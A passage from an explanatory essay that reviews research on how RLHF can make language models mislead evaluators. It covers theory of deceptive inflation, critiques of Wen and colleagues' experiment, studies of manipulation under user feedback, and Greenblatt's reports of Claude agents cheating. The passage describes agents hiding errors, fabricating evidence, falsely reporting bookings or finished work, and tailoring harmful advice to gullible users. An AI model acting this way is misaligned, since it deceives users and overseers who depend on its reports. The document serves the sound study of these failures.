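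Paul Christiano replied that the result depends on a limit built into the example, where the model can't become more truthful and more persuasive at once. Filtering gets around this limit by generating many samples and choosing the best. Marks was also sceptical that the example had much to do with the problems people observe in RLHF. The example is a good illustration of how training can break a useful correlation, but weak evidence that it usually does.

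Filtering does have an advantage when a reward model scores an output far too high. Another commenter, LawrenceC, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. A filter that keeps every score above 99 keeps about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so the model would produce the adversarial sentence about once in every 10,000 outputs. Under the exponential formula with β at 10, the adversarial sentence gets at least *e*⁹⁹⁹⁰ times the multiplier of any ordinary sentence, and the model would produce almost nothing else. Approval rates avoid this problem because they can't exceed 1, and a developer can also cap a reward model's scores.

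Buck cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the score used in training had a similar relationship to a separate "gold" score under the two methods. Davidad replied that the gold score corresponded to a person clicking thumbs up or down, whereas the worry was how far those clicks differ from what a research group would conclude with unlimited time. So the experiment is evidence about how well a reward model imitates evaluators, and much less about the failures evaluators miss.

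### An evaluator who sees only the log

The approval rates in these examples are assumed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts earlier, with what an evaluator sees and concludes from it.

The main example is an AI agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. If the agent runs the CUDA installation normally, the log records success or failure. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation then still appears in the log, but a failed one leaves no message, so the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had installed the driver and stopped.

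Each sequence of events has a *return*, the total reward it should receive. The return is 11 if the agent installs both packages and 1 if it stops after the driver. When the CUDA installation fails, the return is −4 if the agent logs the failure and −5 if the agent hides it, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

An evaluator who finds no message about CUDA has to guess what happened. Suppose they think it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. They value the silent log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. This is a poor score, but it is better than the −4 for an honest error message. If the installation succeeds half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

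| What the agent does | True return | Observed return | Evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The observed return is the return that the evaluator, on average, believes the agent achieved. RLHF selects the agent that hides errors because that agent has the highest observed return.

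A more suspicious evaluator doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability *s*, they value it at 1 − 6*s*, which is better than −4 whenever *s* is below 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding something would still train it to hide things. More generally, if concealment makes a failure worse by *r*, training favours concealment whenever

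$$s < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If the evaluator minds concealment much more, with *r* at 20, a suspicion above 20% is enough to stop the agent from hiding errors. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the point this formula predicts.

### How a worse policy can look best

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about *policies*, or ways of choosing actions. If each course of events always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy π with the highest average observed return, *J*ₒᵦₛ(π), even if another policy has a higher average true return, *J(π)*.

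Let π* be a policy with the highest true return, and let π be a worse policy that looks best to the evaluator. Define the evaluation error of a policy as

$$\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Subtracting one policy's error from the other's and rearranging gives

$$\Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*) = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big]$$

Since π looks best, the first bracket can't be negative. Therefore

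$$\Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*) \;\geq\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$$

A worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much in evaluation error as it loses in true return. In the installation example, hiding errors gains 1.5 in evaluation error and loses 0.5 in true return. Li and colleagues build on the same inequality when they require the penalty for deception to exceed what the agent gains from evaluation error.

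There are two ways to gain evaluation error. The evaluator can overestimate the policy more, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each, with the truly best policy as the standard of comparison:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates it more, on average, and its observed return is higher.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less, on average, and its true return is lower.

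The main theorem says that a policy π that looks best but isn't truly best must show at least one of these, provided that the truly best policy, π*, doesn't look equally good. This follows almost directly from the inequality. The gain in evaluation error from π* to π is positive, and it equals the increase in overestimation plus the decrease in underestimation, so at least one of those changes must be positive. The other half of each definition holds because π looks better than π* but is truly worse.

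In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, explained both terms to Filan using the example of a child whose parents want the house clean. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it, even though the detour takes longer and interrupts the television they are trying to watch.

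Overjustification shows how an evaluator's suspicion can lead training to favour a worse policy. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to install the driver and stop. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that policy at −4.4, although it is worth 1. The same evaluator correctly values trying to install CUDA with full error messages at −2.5, because nothing is hidden, so RLHF selects the attempt. Most of the resulting failures are *noticed* ones, which the agent accepts because a silent log would be rated lower even with no failure to hide. So the theorem doesn't imply that evaluators will miss every error that training produces.

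Trust can be just as harmful. In a second example, the agent has to install Python and then a package called NumPy, and the default log records only errors. A silent log means either that NumPy installed or that the agent never tried. If NumPy would install successfully half the time, and the alternative is a detailed log that the evaluator counts as a one-point loss, the agent does best by skipping the installation once the evaluator thinks silence means success more than 30% of the time. If the evaluator puts that figure at 90%, it overestimates an agent that skipped the installation by 4.5 points.

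Lang and colleagues also describe an evaluator whom no policy could fool on average. This evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly about probabilities, so the observed return of every policy equals its true return. For example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always discards error messages would read a silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that evaluators would benefit from knowing how the system usually behaves as well as seeing its output.

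### What counts as deception here

The word "deceptive" may suggest something about an agent's thoughts, but Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately left those out of the mathematical definition. The definition applies if an agent learns by trial and error to do things that give people false beliefs, and those beliefs improve its score. The robot hand therefore meets it.

The definition also has odd consequences. Whether a policy counts as deceptive depends partly on how badly the evaluator forms beliefs. Emmons considered a robot that opens a refrigerator door, after which its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He thought the definition made most sense for policies produced by training, because training would keep such behaviour only if it won approval. Filan pointed out that if the best policy kept people unusually well informed, an ordinary policy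 might count as deceptive just for informing them less. The authors had considered letting people choose a different policy for comparison, but decided that this would make it too easy to change what the definition meant.

The inequality still holds, because it doesn't depend on a theory of deception. But it doesn't imply that training will find the policy that looks best, or that this policy will be much worse than the truly best one. When the honest installation already has the highest observed return, RLHF selects it.

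### Allowing for what evaluators believe

Developers could try to correct the feedback if they knew what the evaluators believed. An evaluator who approves the robot hand's empty grasp presumably thinks the hand is holding the object. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as feedback on the behaviour the evaluator *thinks* they saw. The system then learns that people like grasping, and hovering in front of the camera is not rewarded.

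They describe each output by its features. A program, for instance, may contain a security vulnerability or a syntax error, and it may be simple and valid to different degrees. The evaluator's score for a program is the sum of the value they place on each feature, multiplied by how much of that feature they believe is present:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (\text{believed amount of feature } i) \times (\text{value of feature } i)$$

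In one example, an evaluator scores four programs and believes that none contains a vulnerability, though one does. The scores are enough to work out how the evaluator values syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but not vulnerabilities. A system could therefore fit the scores perfectly and still assign a positive value to vulnerabilities.

Developers can fix this with one more program. Suppose it has the same features as the program with the missed vulnerability, but this time the evaluator notices the problem. If, for example, the evaluator gives the first program 2 and the second −6, the difference of −8 is the value they place on a vulnerability. The developers can then work out that the first program should also have scored −6.

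The method can therefore recover the right values even though the evaluator still misses some failures. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about the value of any output. One way to ensure this is to show evaluators a wide enough range of outputs that the combinations of features they believe they have seen can be added and subtracted to produce the real features of every possible output.

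The assumptions are demanding. The value evaluators place on an output has to be the sum of the values they place on its features. Developers also need the evaluators' scores, the real features of each output and the features the evaluators believe it has. In the example, someone has to know that the first program contains a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it, and a developer who knows that could often just correct the score.

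The proposal would be more useful if a model could supply some of this knowledge. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a richer model in place of an exact copy of the evaluator's beliefs, as long as it is complete and can represent all the same values and feedback. They suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model, whose internal representations might already distinguish a vulnerable program from a safe one. The suggestion is preliminary, and the paper's results are theoretical.

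Lang and colleagues tested an earlier version, which modelled beliefs about whole courses of events, in four settings of their installation examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. Allowing for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback left some ambiguity. In the fourth, the agent continued to hide errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A system could therefore assign an extremely high value to success with error messages suppressed, and no amount of further feedback on the same logs would correct it.

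Developers may not need to know evaluators' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback and an accurate model of those beliefs would be enough to determine the returns, sufficiently small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But when two behaviours look identical to the evaluator and differ in value, developers need information beyond the evaluator's feedback to tell which is better.

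### Larger penalties for rarer detection

Developers might instead accept that evaluators will miss most hidden failures and severely punish the few they catch. Saunders develops this idea for the informed oversight problem in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, quoting the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

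Suppose honest work earns *h*, and a hidden failure earns *g* more than that if nobody detects it. The evaluator detects it with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *P*. The hidden failure earns *h* + *g* − *qP* on average, which is less than *h* only if

$$P > \frac{g}{q}$$

The penalty must exceed the gain, *g*, divided by the probability of detection, *q*. In the earlier story about plagiarism, *g* is 2 and *q* is 10%, so the total penalty must exceed 20. The lost payment accounts for 8 of that, so the fine must be more than 12. If the overseer finds the source only 1% of the time, the total penalty must exceed 200.

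This can work very well. On the hard task where hidden failures made up more than 88% of outputs, a penalty of 5 points per flag reduces the reward for a hidden failure to 0.9 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4. Correct outputs still earn 1, since the evaluator never flags them. With β at 0.1 as before, correct outputs rise from 1% to 95%. The evaluator is no better at spotting hidden failures, but each flag now lowers the reward by much more.

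The penalty works because the evaluator never flags correct outputs. If it also flagged 10% of correct outputs, the penalty would fall equally on them and on failures, and hidden failures would remain 20 times as common as correct outputs. If it flagged 15% of correct outputs, a bigger penalty would raise that ratio. The evaluator can miss most failures, as long as it flags a larger share of failures than of correct outputs.

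If the probability of detection is zero, the average penalty *qP* is zero however large *P* is. This is the case for the messages hidden in the cat pictures. Saunders therefore requires a method that detects forbidden actions with a probability above zero, however small.

A tiny probability of detection can also amount to zero in practice. Suppose the evaluator detects one hidden failure in a million, and the model produces 10,000 hidden failures during training. There is a 99% chance that the evaluator catches none. Training would then reward the failures every time and never apply the enormous penalty. Saunders assumes that the agent understands the reward scheme and can anticipate a punishment it has never received. Selection by trial and error involves no such understanding, so a penalty that is never applied can't affect it.

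Another problem is that the developer may not know *q*, the probability of detection. A developer who believes that *q* is 10% will set the penalty a little above 20 in the plagiarism case. If the true figure is 1%, the average penalty for copying is only about 0.2, which is less than the gain of 2. Sometimes the developer can design the check so that *q* is known. Saunders imagines an overseer who checks a random selection of books from a library. If it reads 100 out of a million and the copied passage comes from one book in the library, *q* is exactly 1 in 10,000, and the penalty should exceed 20,000. This calculation does not apply if the writer copied from a book outside the library.

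Saunders suggests using a lower bound when the exact probability of detection is unknown. This preserves the deterrent, because the penalty will be at least as large as necessary, but it also punishes honest mistakes heavily. Suppose the developer assumes a detection rate of 0.1% and sets the penalty at just over 2,000 points. If an honest writer has a 0.5% chance of accidentally resembling another book and being noticed by the overseer, the writer expects to lose about 10 points on a story worth 6, and would do better to write nothing. Saunders gives the example of an agent that analyses an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so much has been written about Shakespeare that accidental plagiarism is more likely.

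Agents that are unsure what the overseer forbids also have a reason to prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect. Training with a single fixed penalty selects for failures that are hard to detect. A penalty of 20 removes failures that gain 2 points if the evaluator catches them more than 10% of the time, but leaves those it catches less often. To deter those as well, the developer needs to know how rarely they are caught. Five caught failures might be five out of 50, which calls for a penalty above 20, or five out of 5,000, which calls for one above 2,000, and the developer can't tell which from the evaluator's flags alone.

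## Experiments on whether training misleads human evaluators

Researchers can test whether training makes evaluators miss more failures by choosing tasks with known answers, hiding the answers from the evaluators, and counting the failures they miss before and after the model is trained. Wen and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Many researchers cite the result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but a later re-examination of the code casts doubt on much of it.

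### Two tasks with hidden answer keys

The first task, from the QuALITY dataset, was reading comprehension. The model got a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that had received the most votes from people. It had to choose one and argue for it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were correct. The second task, from the APPS dataset, was to write a Python program that solved a given problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

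Wen and colleagues used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained each model to imitate existing solutions, then used reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models. The *task-specific* one was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about the same kind of passage. The *general* one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

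The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The results of this check correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

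Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each, with the passage on the screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset. None of them saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct verdicts. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

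Reading one of these passages in full would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so in three minutes the evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of it.

### More approval, but hardly more correct answers

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
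| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

"Wrong verdicts" include both false alarms and missed failures. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than random guessing.

Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. Correct answers replacing visible failures, as in the earlier filtering example, can't explain it either, because the share of reading answers that were wrong stayed at about half after training with the general reward. The rise from 46.7% to 70.2% therefore implies that unnoticed failures became more common, as Wentworth's stronger claim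 predicts, growing from roughly 23% to 35% of all reading answers.

The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They spent the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming), so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest because it comes from ten people and only just passes the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049).

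As a control, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain why wrong answers became so much more convincing, and the flaws in the rewards must have contributed.

### How the wrong answers won approval

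Even before RLHF, the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The model also sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to catch. After RLHF, its invented evidence was more convincing. When asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked.

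One pair of faulty programs shows how a worse program can look better. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, and it was clearly organised, so evaluators could quickly find the mistake in one of its functions. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops and conditions were hard to follow. Evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, and the program passed them all.

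Wen and colleagues found the same pattern across the trained model's faulty programs, which had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. They were also less likely to contain the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Training had rewarded any program that passed two easy tests, whatever its other faults.

An automatic detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of wrongdoing didn't help either. It did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. A detector that catches planted failures may therefore miss those that arise unintentionally in training.

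### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track) that much of the effect came from faults in the experiment. They had planned to build on the original work by using AI evaluators in place of people, and began by rerunning its code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

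Chandna and colleagues noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before any reinforcement learning. They looked for the cause and found two problems in the code.

The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could assess whether an argument sounded right but could not check its quotations against the story. The model in training was given the story, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer. It rated 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient.

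So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These are close to the worst conditions in the theory of selection, because honest success is rare and the reward gives it little advantage. Wen and colleagues described their training as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with studies that deliberately induce deception. Chandna and colleagues think the experiment belongs with those studies, because a company that found such faults in its own training would fix them.

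They also complain that the original paper never mentions these features. This is slightly overstated, because an appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the story isn't among them. But the same list omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, which did see part of it, so most readers would probably assume the omission was shorthand.

### What happened when the model could read the story

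Chandna and colleagues then replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble those in earlier experiments on debate. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

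To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model:

| | Model | Access to the story | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, rerun | Llama-2-7B | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | Falls slightly |
| All three changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Full, for both | Rises from 49% to 72% |
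| New model and instructions only | Llama-3.1-8B | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | Stays close to chance |

The result in the last row is a problem for both sides. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking (rising reward with falling accuracy) entirely to the missing information. Yet when they restored those faults, the reward hacking didn't return. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it, and the researchers didn't test which. This makes the original result look fragile, since it disappeared even with the original experiment's most serious faults in place. Access to the story did clearly let the model learn to answer correctly.

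Their definition of reward hacking also requires more than the original claim does, because evaluators can be misled more often without any fall in accuracy. In the original experiment, approval rose while correctness stayed about level. The same thing could have happened in the last row, but finding out would require people to judge the answers, which nobody was asked to do.

### The original authors' reply

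Wen and colleagues responded in a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to imitate flawed human supervision. They had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They also point out that popular training software commonly truncates texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid truncation. They defend hiding the story by arguing that people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long reference text.

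The last point is a good one in general, because reward models often score claims they can't check, even when nobody has introduced a bug. But a person with three minutes and the story on the screen can at least search it for a quotation that seems suspicious, which this reward model could not do. The people whose judgements were behind the task-specific reward had no time limit, and although they couldn't read the whole story, they had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

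Truncation is harder to defend as a model of human supervision, because it handicaps the system being supervised. It may be common, but a developer who wants correct answers has good reason to give the model the full text. In the control experiment, training on true correctness improved the reading answers. If that experiment used the same shortened stories, the result suggests that they still contained something to learn from. The limit on what the reward model could see would then be the more important of the two faults.

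Wen and colleagues maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that "intentionality is a spectrum" and that people may draw the line differently. Their intentions matter less than how closely the set-up resembles companies' actual training when judging whether training favours unnoticed failures.

### How much of the result survives

The re-examination by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps, because they retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Each run took eight large processors about three days, the most their academic budget allowed.

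Chandna and colleagues did no retraining on the programming task, where the faults seem milder. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward came from running each program on two tests, so it did contain information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on this task. The programming result is therefore the better evidence of the two, despite the small number of evaluators and the hand-written reward.

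We also can't tell from an accuracy of 72% how the miss rate changed. Suppose evaluators missed 46.7% of the repaired model's failures before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original experiment with the general reward. Unnoticed failures would still have fallen from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because the model made far fewer mistakes. Users would be better off overall, though each remaining mistake would be harder to catch.

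It is reasonable to conclude that training on a reward with partial information can make failures more convincing to real people, since this happened in both programming and reading tasks. But the original figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues still consider it clear in theory that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

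### Newer studies of trust and persuasion

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats the before-and-after comparison with a current model, full information and human evaluators, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the argument.

Some experiments examine how optimisation changes a model's language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. This fits the original claim, but counting misleading phrases doesn't show how many people they misled.

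Experiments on political persuasion measure the effect on people more directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that using a reward model to select persuasive replies made models more persuasive, but the average gain was only 0.63 percentage points for leading models that their developers had already trained. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten divisive political issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its influence on readers' opinions, but further training on which arguments had proved more persuasive added almost nothing.

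These results count against the idea that any training on human preferences quickly makes a model highly persuasive. They are weaker evidence about whether readers miss errors, because most of the issues had no correct answer. The researchers were also trying to make the models persuasive, whereas the worry about RLHF is that it could do so as a side effect.

Other studies have found conflicting evidence on whether an AI model's explanations help people catch its mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants could not verify the model's answers. Showing them its reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, were 72.5% accurate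 with explanations, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer.

The difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation against the text. Even so, participants corrected only 47.5% of the model's wrong answers. If being able to check the text does explain the difference, explanations are most likely to mislead evaluators when they have the least to check them against, such as when an explanation includes an invented quotation from a story they have no time to read.

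*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time. The researchers had instructed it to mislead, so the result shows how easily people can be misled, but not whether training would produce such an assistant.

### When users give the ratings

So far the ratings have mostly come from people hired to judge. Companies can also train on feedback from their own users, such as a thumbs-up, which costs them nothing and reflects what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what might go wrong. Carroll also co-wrote the re-examination.

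They used simulated users, played by AI models, in four settings:

- *Therapy.* A user talks about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rates the reply.
- *Booking.* A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see that it has failed.
- *Advice.* A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time.
- *Politics.* A user asks a question that gives away their political views.

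In each round of training, the model talked to many simulated users and learned from the conversations they rated highest and lowest. It started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour.

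The booking case is the clearest example of an unnoticed failure, much like the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' example. In the therapy case, by contrast, the user knows exactly what the model said and likes it, so calling the reply a failure depends on what is good for the user, or on what they would say on reflection.

Most people seeking help probably don't want encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a small share of "gameable" users, whose approval the model could win by harmful means. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while treating everyone else properly. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between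 this model and the original, because the harmful behaviour appeared only with gameable users.

The researchers tried to prevent this behaviour by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter did not recognise this behaviour as harmful, so training favoured it. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place.

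The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, but the re-examination of that study has made this evidence less convincing.

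How much a model exploits users also depends on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters on versions of three of these settings, again with simulated users. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting but more in the advice and politics settings. The therapy instructions cast the model as a therapist and explicitly described the user's vulnerability, which seems to have made larger models cautious. In the other two settings, the only clue to the user's vulnerability was their writing style, which larger models were better at recognizing.

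Safety training appears to explain the caution, since two mid-sized models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest ones. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from replies it already gave fairly often. The earlier experiments picked the best and worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data.

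### How users differ from paid evaluators

The ability to tell users apart is the main reason why their ratings are easier to exploit. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with 2% of users and loses one point with the other 98%. If the model has to treat everyone alike, the harmful reply changes its average rating by

$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.96$$

so training discourages it. If the model can recognise the 2% and save the harmful reply for them, its average rating rises by 0.02. The gain is small, but it is still a gain, and it costs nothing with anyone else.

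A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge its output, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which lets a model tailor its tricks to them. Williams and colleagues note that paid evaluators also reveal information about themselves if they chat with the model before rating it. A model can use tricks that work on nearly everyone, such as fabricating a statistic, whether or not it knows anything about the reader.

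Paid evaluators and users also judge different things. A company can tell its evaluators to follow guidelines and check facts, while users react to whatever pleases or annoys them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict when users would give a reply a heart (a "Love" reaction) and combined it with the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts.

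The version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more hearts than the original, but scored 16% lower for helpfulness on a reward model trained on paid evaluators' preferences. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower for helpfulness. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and said "bye" more often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Some conversations with the strongest version were little more than repeated goodbyes. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when refusing was right.

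The goodbyes were easy to spot, so this is hardly a hidden failure. But judged by hearts alone, the chatbot would have seemed to be improving, and only a second set of ratings showed what it was losing. Hearts are also rare, at about one for every thousand replies. A user who gives no heart may have disliked the reply, missed a mistake in it or not bothered to react, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

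One advantage users have over paid evaluators is that they live with the results. If a chatbot falsely claims to have booked a flight, the user will find out at the airport, but the thumbs-up they gave at the time may already have been used in training.

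## Evidence from AI agents on work that is hard to check

Other failures can be harder to discover than a false flight booking. Someone who gives an AI agent several days' worth of programming or research may have little besides the agent's own report to judge the work by, and checking it properly could take almost as long as doing it. If training favours failures that evaluators overlook, such failures should be common in this kind of work.

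In April 2026, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a detailed account of such failures in the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It describes his experience with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often thought a project was going well, then discovered that the agent had done much less than its reports implied.

### Unfinished work with a good report

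In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other things while it waits, and to let users interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model did not add a way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

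Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

The parts the models skipped tended to be the harder ones, where a program couldn't easily check the result. Greenblatt tried to make Opus 4.5 finish by giving it firm instructions, a checklist and a second AI model to review its work. Opus 4.5 made excuses, such as time constraints that didn't exist. He then blocked it from stopping until it output a set sentence declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task. It sometimes output the sentence when this was false.

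Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mainly to its ability to handle longer texts. But it cheated much more, getting good results by methods the user obviously wouldn't accept. On some kinds of task, it cheated well over half the time. The comparison is imperfect because Greenblatt had started giving the models harder tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out.

### Write-ups that convinced AI reviewers

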